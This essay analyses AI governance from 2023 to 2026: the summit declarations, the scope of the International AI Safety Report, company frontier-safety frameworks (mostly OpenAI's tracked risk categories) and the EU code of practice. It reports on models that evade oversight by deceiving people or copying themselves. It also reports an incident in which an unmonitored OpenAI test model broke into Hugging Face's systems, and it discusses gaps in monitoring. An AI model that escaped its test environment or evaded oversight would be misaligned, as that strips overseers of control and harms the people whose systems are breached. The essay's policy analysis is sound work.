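Delegates also had the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, which covered a wider range of harms than the guide. It discussed job losses, biased decisions and the spread of false information alongside weapons and loss of control. It included examples of AI systems nudging users towards harmful actions, and the risk that a model might suggest a toxic substance as medicine. By its own account, the paper omitted many risks and covered "only a few societal harms".

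The paper was narrower in its choice of systems, excluding tools that can't do a wide variety of tasks, such as the image generator DALL·E 3. People who make fake sexual pictures of others often use image generators, so the exclusion left this harm at the edge of the subject, as it had been in Oxford in 2017 and at DeepMind in 2021. The section on societal harms did discuss realistic fakes, but mainly as a threat to public trust in information.

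On the first day, delegates split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on responses. According to the UK government's programme, three of the four risk tables covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. People tend to start by giving listed categories equal weight, and anyone who did so with the four risk tables would have given all those social harms together a quarter of the total.

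But the strongest language about systems already in use came from the roundtable on society, which had to divide its time among the most subjects. According to the UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that roundtable reported that existing frontier AI was already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control reported that current systems were relatively easy to control and did not present an existential risk, though it could not rule one out for future systems.

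### Who was invited

Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wanted about 100 guests. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that he cited the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended.

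The UK government's guest list names 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 industry organisations, 27 foreign governments and seven international bodies, but no trade unions. Most of the 46 are universities, research institutes and think tanks, though the list also includes a few prominent critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that most of the civil society groups in London that week were not on the list and met at the British Library instead.

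Bletchley covered a narrow set of risks but included a wider range of countries. CSIS counts nine governments there that did not belong to any of the main existing forums on AI, which were the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The nine included China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Kenya could therefore discuss frontier AI at Bletchley but had no seat in some of the forums to which the UK had assigned bias and misinformation.

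### The open letter and the organisers' answer

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and union federations from the United States and Europe also signed.

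The letter criticized the summit as a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and objected that the companies building frontier systems were also shaping the rules for them. Its own examples of harm were people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled when they apply for a loan, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists being squeezed out by large technology companies. It called for the people most exposed to these harms to take part on equal terms.

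Sunak had defended the focus in a speech a few days earlier, saying that existential risk was not something people needed to lose sleep over now, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The agenda had also broadened somewhat before the letter appeared. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal had focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had added subjects such as misinformation after feedback over the summer.

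The organisers gave their fullest answer to the letter on 8 November, when Clifford gave evidence to MPs, although the MPs had asked him about the summit in general and not about the letter. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that bias counted as a safety risk and pointed to the roundtable on society. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also accepted that it was "completely legitimate" to say that AI's harms went far beyond catastrophic ones, and said that how broadly to define "safety" was one of the questions the summit had left open.

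Bias was on the agenda, as Clifford said, but the most concrete agreement he described to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee covered only the most extreme risks, not bias. Nine developers of large language models had agreed to let governments test their next models for those risks before release. This supports part of the letter's complaint, whether or not worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. A union at the summit could at least have asked why nobody planned to test hiring software.

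### What the Bletchley Declaration still mentioned

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement published by the UK government, covers a broader set of risks than the summit's reputation suggests. It notes that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and poses significant risks there. The signatories listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues that need attention, and called all of them "critically important". They turned to frontier AI only after listing these issues, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

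The declaration's closing plan of work is narrower and covers only frontier AI. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies to deal with them, such as safety tests. The declaration leaves privacy and bias to existing forums, so an official could quote it to show that governments cared about biased decisions, but it assigns no new work on them.

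### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union (EU) adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. It welcomes the work of national AI safety institutes and notes company promises that included the frontier frameworks.

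The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One example they gave of a severe risk was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to develop proposals before the next summit. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

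The same ministers also discussed energy-efficient chips, access to AI for small firms, retraining for workers and help for developing countries. Their statement shows that Indonesia, Kenya and the United States could agree on one document covering both biological weapons and digital divides.

France dropped "safety" from the title of the third summit, held in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. In the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants from more than 100 countries say they aim to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. They also discussed energy use, the future of work and the concentration of the AI market. In one paragraph, they praise the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul. IISD's *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI* reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed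 the statement.

The United States and the UK did not sign the statement. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The UK government, which had started the summit series, said the statement did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with national security, one of the series' original subjects.

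India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its agenda had seven headings: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The Indian embassy in Belgrade published the final text, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), with a list of endorsers. The list has 87 countries, including China, the United States and the UK, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Other Indian sources give slightly different totals. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

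### The final texts side by side

The table below shows how often "risk" and "safety" appear in the body of each text, including plurals and phrases such as "risk-based". The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories.

| Text | "Risk" | "Safety" | Harms and problems mentioned | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 18 | 12 | Cyber and biological misuse, loss of control, disinformation, bias, privacy | 28 countries and the EU |
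| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 4 | 8 | Digital divides | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 22 | 20 | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, energy use | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | 4 | Damage to reliable information, digital divides, market concentration, energy use | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | Demand for energy and natural resources | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD |

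New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, which brought the number of countries to 29.

As the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, has pointed out, the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". It doesn't use "safe" or "harm" either. The declaration is shorter than Bletchley's, but not by enough to explain their absence. It comes closest to discussing risk in a short section on secure and trusted AI, where the participants note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important but don't name any of those aspects.

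Word counts from the leaders' texts alone, however, can wrongly suggest that governments had lost interest in risk by May 2024. Leaders used "risk" 18 times at Bletchley and four times in Seoul, but a day later ministers used it 22 times and described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. Use of the word did not fall sharply until the Paris summit.

By the New Delhi summit, the agenda had moved away from extinction and weapons, but it had not taken up the harms that the open letter raised in 2023. The New Delhi declaration does not mention privacy, bias, surveillance or human rights, and it refers to workers only as people who need new skills. It has by far the most signatories, but it covers fewer of the campaigners' concerns than the Bletchley Declaration, which came from the meeting they criticised as too narrow.

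### The scope of the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, ministers also commissioned a shared scientific report. Clifford told MPs that it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, though he was careful about the comparison. Each government would nominate an expert, most of them would come from universities, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the work. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

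Bengio and colleagues wrote about general-purpose AI, which is a wider category than frontier AI because it also includes less advanced models. They sorted the risks in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories covered much of what the Bletchley organisers had assigned to other forums, including bias and job losses. They also covered privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research.

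The scope still excluded narrow programs, including most software that scores loan applications or predicts where crimes will happen. It therefore left out several of the harms in the open letter.

When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to frontier AI, they dropped the separate sections on market concentration, the global research gap, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They kept job losses and added a section on human autonomy, which considers whether people become too dependent on AI, including AI companions.

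The report and the summits therefore moved in opposite directions. In 2025 a fairly broad report went to a summit where severe risks received little attention. The 2026 report focused on the frontier and had no section on the gap between countries, which the hosts of that year's summit on access and development most wanted to close. Leaving that subject to other bodies, including the new United Nations (UN) scientific panel, was reasonable over the longer term. But the panel had barely started work in February 2026, so the report dropped some subjects before another body was ready to take them up.

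### Did the wider agendas achieve anything?

Supporters of the change say that the later hosts brought in people and problems that Bletchley had neglected. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) argues that the earlier summits emphasised frontier risks and voluntary commitments, while India "widened the lens" to include economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. For a country where few people have access to advanced AI, missing out on its benefits may well be more pressing than a model that escapes human control. Critics reply that the hosts dropped the gravest dangers and got little in return. The best way to judge between the two sides is to look at what governments promised at each summit and what they then did.

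The commitments made at Bletchley have been kept fairly well. Governments held the next two summits as planned, and the scientific report has appeared in two full editions. The promise to test models before release has been harder to track, because it was voluntary and governments do not publish every result. It did lead to some tests, including joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the British and American safety institutes carried out before release and published in late 2024.

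The Seoul summit had mixed results. The UK government announced that countries would cooperate through their safety institutes, and the institutes' international network first met in San Francisco that November. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier frameworks. But the ministers' central promise was to work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contains none. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* had opened with that promise.

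At the Paris summit, participants welcomed a plan for the International Energy Agency to monitor AI's energy use, and the agency opened an observatory for this in April 2025. France and its partners also started a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. These results were on subjects not addressed at Bletchley, so the claim that the wider agendas produced little is too strong for Paris.

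The New Delhi commitments are difficult to test. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and in six places the participants only "take note" of something, such as a charter on access to AI or a guide to training workers. The declaration contains no deadlines, amounts of money or named officials, so nobody can show that a government has broken a commitment. By contrast, anyone could see that ministers had missed the deadline from Seoul.

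Both sides are partly right, but about different summits. The Paris summit added subjects to the agenda and acted on at least one. At New Delhi, many more countries took part, and access and skills became central to the agenda, but the declaration contains few commitments those countries could hold anyone to. It also omits severe risks entirely, as the critics say.

Politics is a more likely explanation for the missing words than the new subjects pushing out the old ones, since the Seoul ministers had covered both. The US government changed in January 2025, and its vice president publicly rejected safety as the topic. A host that wanted an American signature therefore had a good reason to avoid the word "safety", whatever it thought about development. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, which fits this explanation, although one signature is weak evidence. In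 2023, both the United States and China had signed a text that mentioned risk 18 times.

Neither group of supporters has much of an answer for the campaigners who wanted binding rules, because none of the summit texts creates a legal duty for anyone. Some of the civil society participants at Bletchley issued their own statement, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They asked for regulation of well-established harms, such as those from software that influences workers' pay or decides who gets social benefits.

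### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Safety returned to the title of an international agreement on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

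Sharing alerts would have been useful during the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. If one of Google's agents broke out of a test environment, the Call would give Google no reason to warn the signatories. The Paris Call had a clearer subject than the New Delhi summit but far fewer participants.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went much further, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Almost every country belongs to the UN, so this could avoid the problem of missing signatories. But it would need agreement among governments that could not settle on thresholds in the nine months between Seoul and Paris.

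In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, and restricted both to the non-military domain. The restriction probably made agreement easier, because the countries with the largest armed forces rarely accept outside scrutiny of their weapons. It also excludes some of the most serious risks, whatever their likelihood.

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, cover part of the gap but not the submarine example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument suggests. An AI system that tracks an enemy's missile submarines isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't fire at anything, but it could give a frightened government a reason to strike first. A panel confined to civilian uses could not examine it either. If Guterres's framework is also limited to civilian uses, governments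 could agree on rules for commercial chatbots and still have nowhere in the UN to discuss that danger as an AI risk.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Its organisers will have to decide whether to put severe risks back on the main agenda. They could begin with the thresholds that ministers wanted to have ready for Paris, which neither of the two later declarations included.

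## Company lists of dangerous capabilities, 2023 to 2026

At the Seoul summit, developers agreed to publish the conditions under which they would hold back a dangerous model. Each company's promise covers only the capabilities on its own list, so an unlisted capability can't delay a release under the company's framework, however strong it becomes.

OpenAI is the most useful case because it has published two different versions of its list. It tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. In August 2026 it announced another revision, after an incident during internal testing.

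### How a capability becomes a tested category

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff start with a threat model, a description of how a capability could lead to severe harm. In biology, one worry is that a model could help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. Staff turn this worry into a threshold, and a model reaches the "High" level if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

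Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and staff can follow up with slower checks, such as trials by outside experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

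A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the 2025 version, staff must halt further development at the Critical level until the company has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI measures a set of "tracked categories" at each covered release. A capability outside them has no threshold, so no score would oblige the Safety Advisory Group to consider holding the model back. Staff may still study the capability, and other company rules may restrict how customers use it.

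### Persuasion and "unknown unknowns" in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, and to release it only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

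For persuasion, a low rating meant the model was about as convincing as a poor article. A medium rating meant it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high rating meant it could dramatically affect elections, and a critical rating meant it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI used persuasion to illustrate how the framework could delay a release. In the example, staff rate a new model high for persuasion. The company then holds the model back until safeguards reduce the rating to medium, and tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal it.

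The sample tests went beyond political articles. One tested whether a long conversation with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs more than a conversation with a real person. The "friend" resembled a companion chatbot, but the test measured political influence, not whether people became attached to it. When OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category to reach medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model.

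OpenAI also acknowledged that its four categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". It assigned its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk nobody had yet identified, and to argue for new categories in a monthly report. The sample scorecard had a row for these risks, rated low. Nobody can really rate a risk they haven't identified, but the row would have prompted staff to consider whether there were any new ones at every update.

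This was a better remedy for a short list than a warning like the one in the fault-tree experiments, because a particular team had to look for what was missing.

The 2025 version provides for reviews of the tracked categories, periodically or when OpenAI learns something significant. This is weaker because a review of existing categories need not include a search for new ones.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains.

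### The categories and criteria of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI divided its list into tracked categories and new research categories, which cover capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the tests for tracking. OpenAI studies the research categories further, and some of them affect the safeguards a model needs if it is already dangerous in a tracked category.

| Tracked in 2023 | Treatment in 2025 |
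|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical threats tracked; nuclear and radiological threats moved to research |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |

OpenAI kept some parts of persuasion under other headings. In 2023 the category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). OpenAI now mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under another research category, models that undermine their own safeguards. Both research categories concern what a model might do to escape control or carry out an attack, so neither covers a model that changes voters' minds for a paying customer.

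OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
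5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so high severity can't make up for failing another one. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it tracks neither. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is mainly a problem of measurement.

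### Three risks under the five criteria

The only formal reason OpenAI gave for dropping persuasion was that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI did not publish a judgment on each criterion. The table applies the wording of OpenAI's criteria to persuasion and two other risks, and several of the answers are debatable.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
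|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass if harms to separate users count together |
| Measurable | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Severe | Pass | Fail, according to OpenAI | Pass if harms to separate users count together |
| Net new | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Depends on the case | Fail if harms to separate users count together |

Biological weapons easily meet the criteria for these lists. A model could give an amateur help that was not available in 2021, and testers can check how useful its answers would be at each stage of an attack. A new pathogen could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine.

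Mass persuasion is harder to judge. Governments spread propaganda long before chatbots existed, but the fourth criterion takes scale and cost into account. In 2023 OpenAI itself argued that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort and that a model could make it almost free, so the risk is probably net new. It is less clear that the risk can be measured, because researchers can test whether a message changes someone's opinion but can't easily work out how a million such messages would affect an election.

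OpenAI used its third criterion, severity, to remove persuasion, but the result depends on which threat the company has in mind. Its definition of severity counts deaths, grave injuries and money, so it gives no weight to the loss of a fair vote. A manipulated election need not kill anyone, and nobody can reliably estimate its financial cost. But someone could also use a persuasive model to incite mass violence, which could kill thousands, and the criterion requires only one plausible threat of that size. In 2023 OpenAI described persuasion at the critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it did not explain in 2025 why that threat no longer counted.

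Whether persuasion meets the fifth criterion also depends on the kind of persuasion. A slow decline in trust fails because the harm is gradual and people can respond. An election result might pass because it takes effect quickly and is very hard to reverse.

Emotional dependence fails for a different reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users and dependence on it gravely harms one in every 100,000 in a year. That is 5,000 people, enough to count as severe if OpenAI adds up harms to separate users. But the harm would build up over the year, and the company could notice the first cases and change the product, so the total is neither instantaneous nor impossible to remedy.

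If OpenAI instead looks at each user separately, a single death is irreversible but far below the severity threshold. Emotional dependence therefore fails one of the two criteria whichever way OpenAI counts. The fifth criterion works much like the UK register's filter against chronic risks, and here it excludes a harm that could reach the severity threshold by accumulating.

Dependence is also hard to measure. A tester can count how often a model discourages a user from seeing friends, but dependence develops over months, and the user's life also affects it. The field already knew about the risk, however, since DeepMind had warned about human-like chatbots in 2021.

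### OpenAI's defence and the critics' answer

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes other ways the company would deal with persuasion. The company relies on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also argues that many problems with persuasion need society-wide remedies. It has supported state bills on labelling the origin of AI content and helps run an industry group that sets technical standards for such labels.

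OpenAI's general defence of its high bar is that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. Other safeguards cover many lesser harms, and a framework that could stop a release for any of them would be hard to run. This is a reasonable argument for a short list, and it also means persuasion did not disappear from the company's work.

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) quoted critics of the decision to downgrade persuasion as a risk. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may pose an existential danger to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive.

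The critics have a good case on timing. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model rated high for persuasion could not be released until safeguards were in place. OpenAI now has no set level of persuasive ability at which it would hold a model back. Its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse apply to customers after release, and closing a propaganda group's account can't undo what its readers have already come to believe.

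The argument about society is also not enough to justify dropping the threshold for persuasion. Biological attacks and cyberattacks require public remedies too, and under the 2025 framework OpenAI is supposed to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better cyberdefence policies, yet it still tracks both risks. OpenAI could have supported laws on AI content and kept a threshold for persuasion, or at least made persuasion a research category.

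OpenAI's work on emotional dependence is an example of work outside the framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model handles emotional reliance among users under 18. The company trains the model not to present itself to these users as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage users of any age to become dependent on it. The new model did better on these tests than its predecessor.

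These are useful safeguards, but the tests use deliberately difficult examples and check whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's rules. They don't measure how many teenagers become dependent on the product. The Preparedness Framework also has no threshold for emotional reliance, so a poor score would not trigger its rules for holding back a model.

### What other developers list

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new level applies to a model that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence did not force OpenAI's decision, which was a choice about what to count.

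Google DeepMind still lists a capability as dangerous only if it could lead to severe harm, which probably excludes most cases of a lonely person relying too much on a chatbot. In April 2026 it also began tracking lower levels of capability, which gives the company a reason to look at a capability before it is strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has not set a threshold for persuasion. It said in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. That reason resembles OpenAI's second criterion and can become circular in the same way.

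In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise it had made in earlier versions to pause if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities. In return, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. The new version also separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take. These changes don't show up in the list of capabilities, but they affect how much protection listing a capability provides.

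OpenAI's 2025 version also lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect people better than the other developer does.

The twelve frameworks published by December 2025 have much in common, according to METR's comparison. Most cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and several cover AI that could automate AI research. Only a few cover manipulation or discrimination. None appears to set a threshold for job losses, the concentration of power or emotional dependence, although members of the public raised most of these concerns when researchers asked them.

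The twelve similar lists are not fully independent judgments. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria and that some of its reports follow Anthropic's example. Such borrowing spreads good methods quickly, but it can also spread omissions. Companies that start from capability thresholds will also tend to choose the same few risks, those in which a model gives an attacker a new skill.

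### The revision announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). During internal testing at OpenAI, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons.

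Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, and the company slowed down when a model came close to the highest threshold. Under the 2025 version of the list, no score for persuasion could have had the same effect. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring it added in response increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. Such demands give companies another reason to keep their lists short.

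In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not published an update when Astra reached it.

The pause was also narrower than the 2025 instruction to halt further development, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In OpenAI's defence, it formally placed Astra at the Critical level only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had described new safeguards, which it judged sufficient, and it released the model two days later. But the framework did not define in advance what safeguards at that level had to achieve, so outsiders had no fixed standard for checking the decision.

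The testing incident exposed a gap in monitoring. A longer list of harms would not have prevented it, because it involved hacking, which OpenAI already tracked. In 2025 the company had warned that a model able to escape its test environment could undermine efforts to control every other risk. But it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

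The framing mistake was therefore the scope of the monitoring. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. It had protected those products better than a model that only its own systems were using.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the planned revision as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity does closely follow the 2023 wording, but the five criteria and the research categories date from 2025. OpenAI describes the revision more modestly, saying it will "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to reflect what future models can do. It has not named any new category of risk.

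OpenAI appears not to have released a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. When it released Astra in September, it still used the 2025 thresholds. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release. OpenAI (2026), a separate document written for regulators in May, covers harmful manipulation, but the company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

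OpenAI's tracked categories remain biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the revision matches OpenAI's description, the company will monitor its models more closely during training and testing but will still have no threshold for persuasion or emotional dependence.

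## Legal lists of severe AI risks in the EU and California, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its list of risks in 2025 because it wrote the list itself. Developers of the most capable models must now also follow lists they did not write. The European Union (EU) has required them to assess "systemic" risks since August 2025, and a California law on "catastrophic" risks took effect in January 2026.

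### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act regulates a general-purpose model more strictly if it poses a systemic risk. The legal definition, which appears in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has three conditions:

- The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
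- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a sudden event, so it could include slow harms that the UK's national register and OpenAI's criteria exclude. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, gives examples ranging from chemical weapons and self-replicating models to discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

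Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a chatbot used by both soldiers and the public, but not software built only to track an enemy's submarines. EU countries control their own national security, so the exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers more than any judgement that military risks are small.

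### How discrimination left the compulsory list

A company can't tell from such a general definition what to test. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show they are meeting their legal duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society commented on the drafts. The experts also held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models.

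The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the draft required developers to base their assessments on six risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

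Some critics thought this list already leaned too far towards unproven dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the drafters had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was evidence (CDT (2024)). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) objected that the categories followed the large developers' own frameworks. It argued that this made it easier to agree with those developers but put smaller companies and outside groups at a disadvantage.

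Hugging Face was more worried about companies using immature AI on a huge scale without harmful intent. Its examples included a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and a model that summarises people's histories to decide who gets unemployment benefits. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition". One of OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face, which makes that objection look much weaker. But nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack, so it also supports Hugging Face's warning about unintentional harm.

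By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had cut the compulsory list to four risks. They made automated AI research part of loss of control. They moved discrimination to a secondary list, which also covered privacy, freedom of expression, environmental damage, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Developers had to consider these risks, but could decide that none of them needed a full assessment.

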